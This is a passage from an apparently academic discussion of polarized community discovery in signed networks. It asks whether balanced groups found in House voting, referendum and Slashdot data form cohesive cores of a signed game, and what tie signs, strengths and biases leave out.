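Later methods for finding such groups include a neural network by Gullo, Mandaglio and Tagarelli (2024) and the search described in *An Efficient Local Search Approach for Polarized Community Discovery in Signed Networks* (2025).

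### Are the groups cohesive?

A balanced group is a useful core only if each member is tied to it at least as strongly as to outsiders. Nobody appears to have checked this for the groups that these searches return. Ordozgoiti and colleagues count the ties inside each group, and Bonchi and colleagues maximise an average, which can be high even if some members have most of their ties outside the group.

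In the network of House members, the published totals imply that at most 521 − 452 = 69 ties lead out of the balanced group. Pruning removes a member only if more of that member's ties lead out of the group than into it, so each removal lowers the number of ties leading out by at least one. Pruning can therefore remove at most 69 members. Ordozgoiti and colleagues report the best member count and the best tie count from ten runs, and the two may come from different runs. If they describe the same group, and if every tie is equally strong and there are no biases, at least 139 of the 219 members form a balanced, cohesive core.

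The totals are inconclusive for the other networks. In the referendum group, the average member has 37 ties inside the group and at most 10 outside, which is promising, but individual members may still fail. On Slashdot, the average member has 4.6 ties inside and could have as many as 9.6 outside, so the group may shrink a great deal or vanish.

The theorem about cores can also apply to groups that are only nearly balanced. Its proof requires only that, for each member, the total strength of satisfied ties within the core, minus that of unsatisfied ones, is at least the total strength of ties to outsiders, allowing for bias. Anyone with the data could check this for the groups of Bonchi and colleagues by computing one sum per member.

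### What a measured sign leaves out

A group that passed would still be a core only if the signs described payoffs. In the signed game, players gain by differing from those with whom they have hostile ties. In Congress, a hostile tie means that two people share fewer bills than chance would predict, and nothing suggests that Blumenauer gained by taking the opposite side from Jackson Lee. Someone who distrusts a reviewer on Epinions will probably ignore the reviews rather than buy whatever the reviewer dislikes. If so, the tie should have weight zero in the game.

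The data also lack the tie strengths that the equilibrium conditions compare. A House member may have 300 ties and care about only five, so counting them equally could make a weak core look cohesive or hide a strong one. The data omit biases too, such as a member's own convictions or the views of their voters, which may influence the member more than any colleague does.

We also can't test the game by checking whether friends end up on the same side if we inferred the friendships from their being on the same side. Watching choices change would give better evidence. If a member switches position on a bill, a friend who gains by matching should become more likely to follow, and an enemy who gains by differing should become less likely to. Measuring these responses would give the game's weights directly, but the responses would be hard to separate from members' reactions to the same news or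 party leaders.
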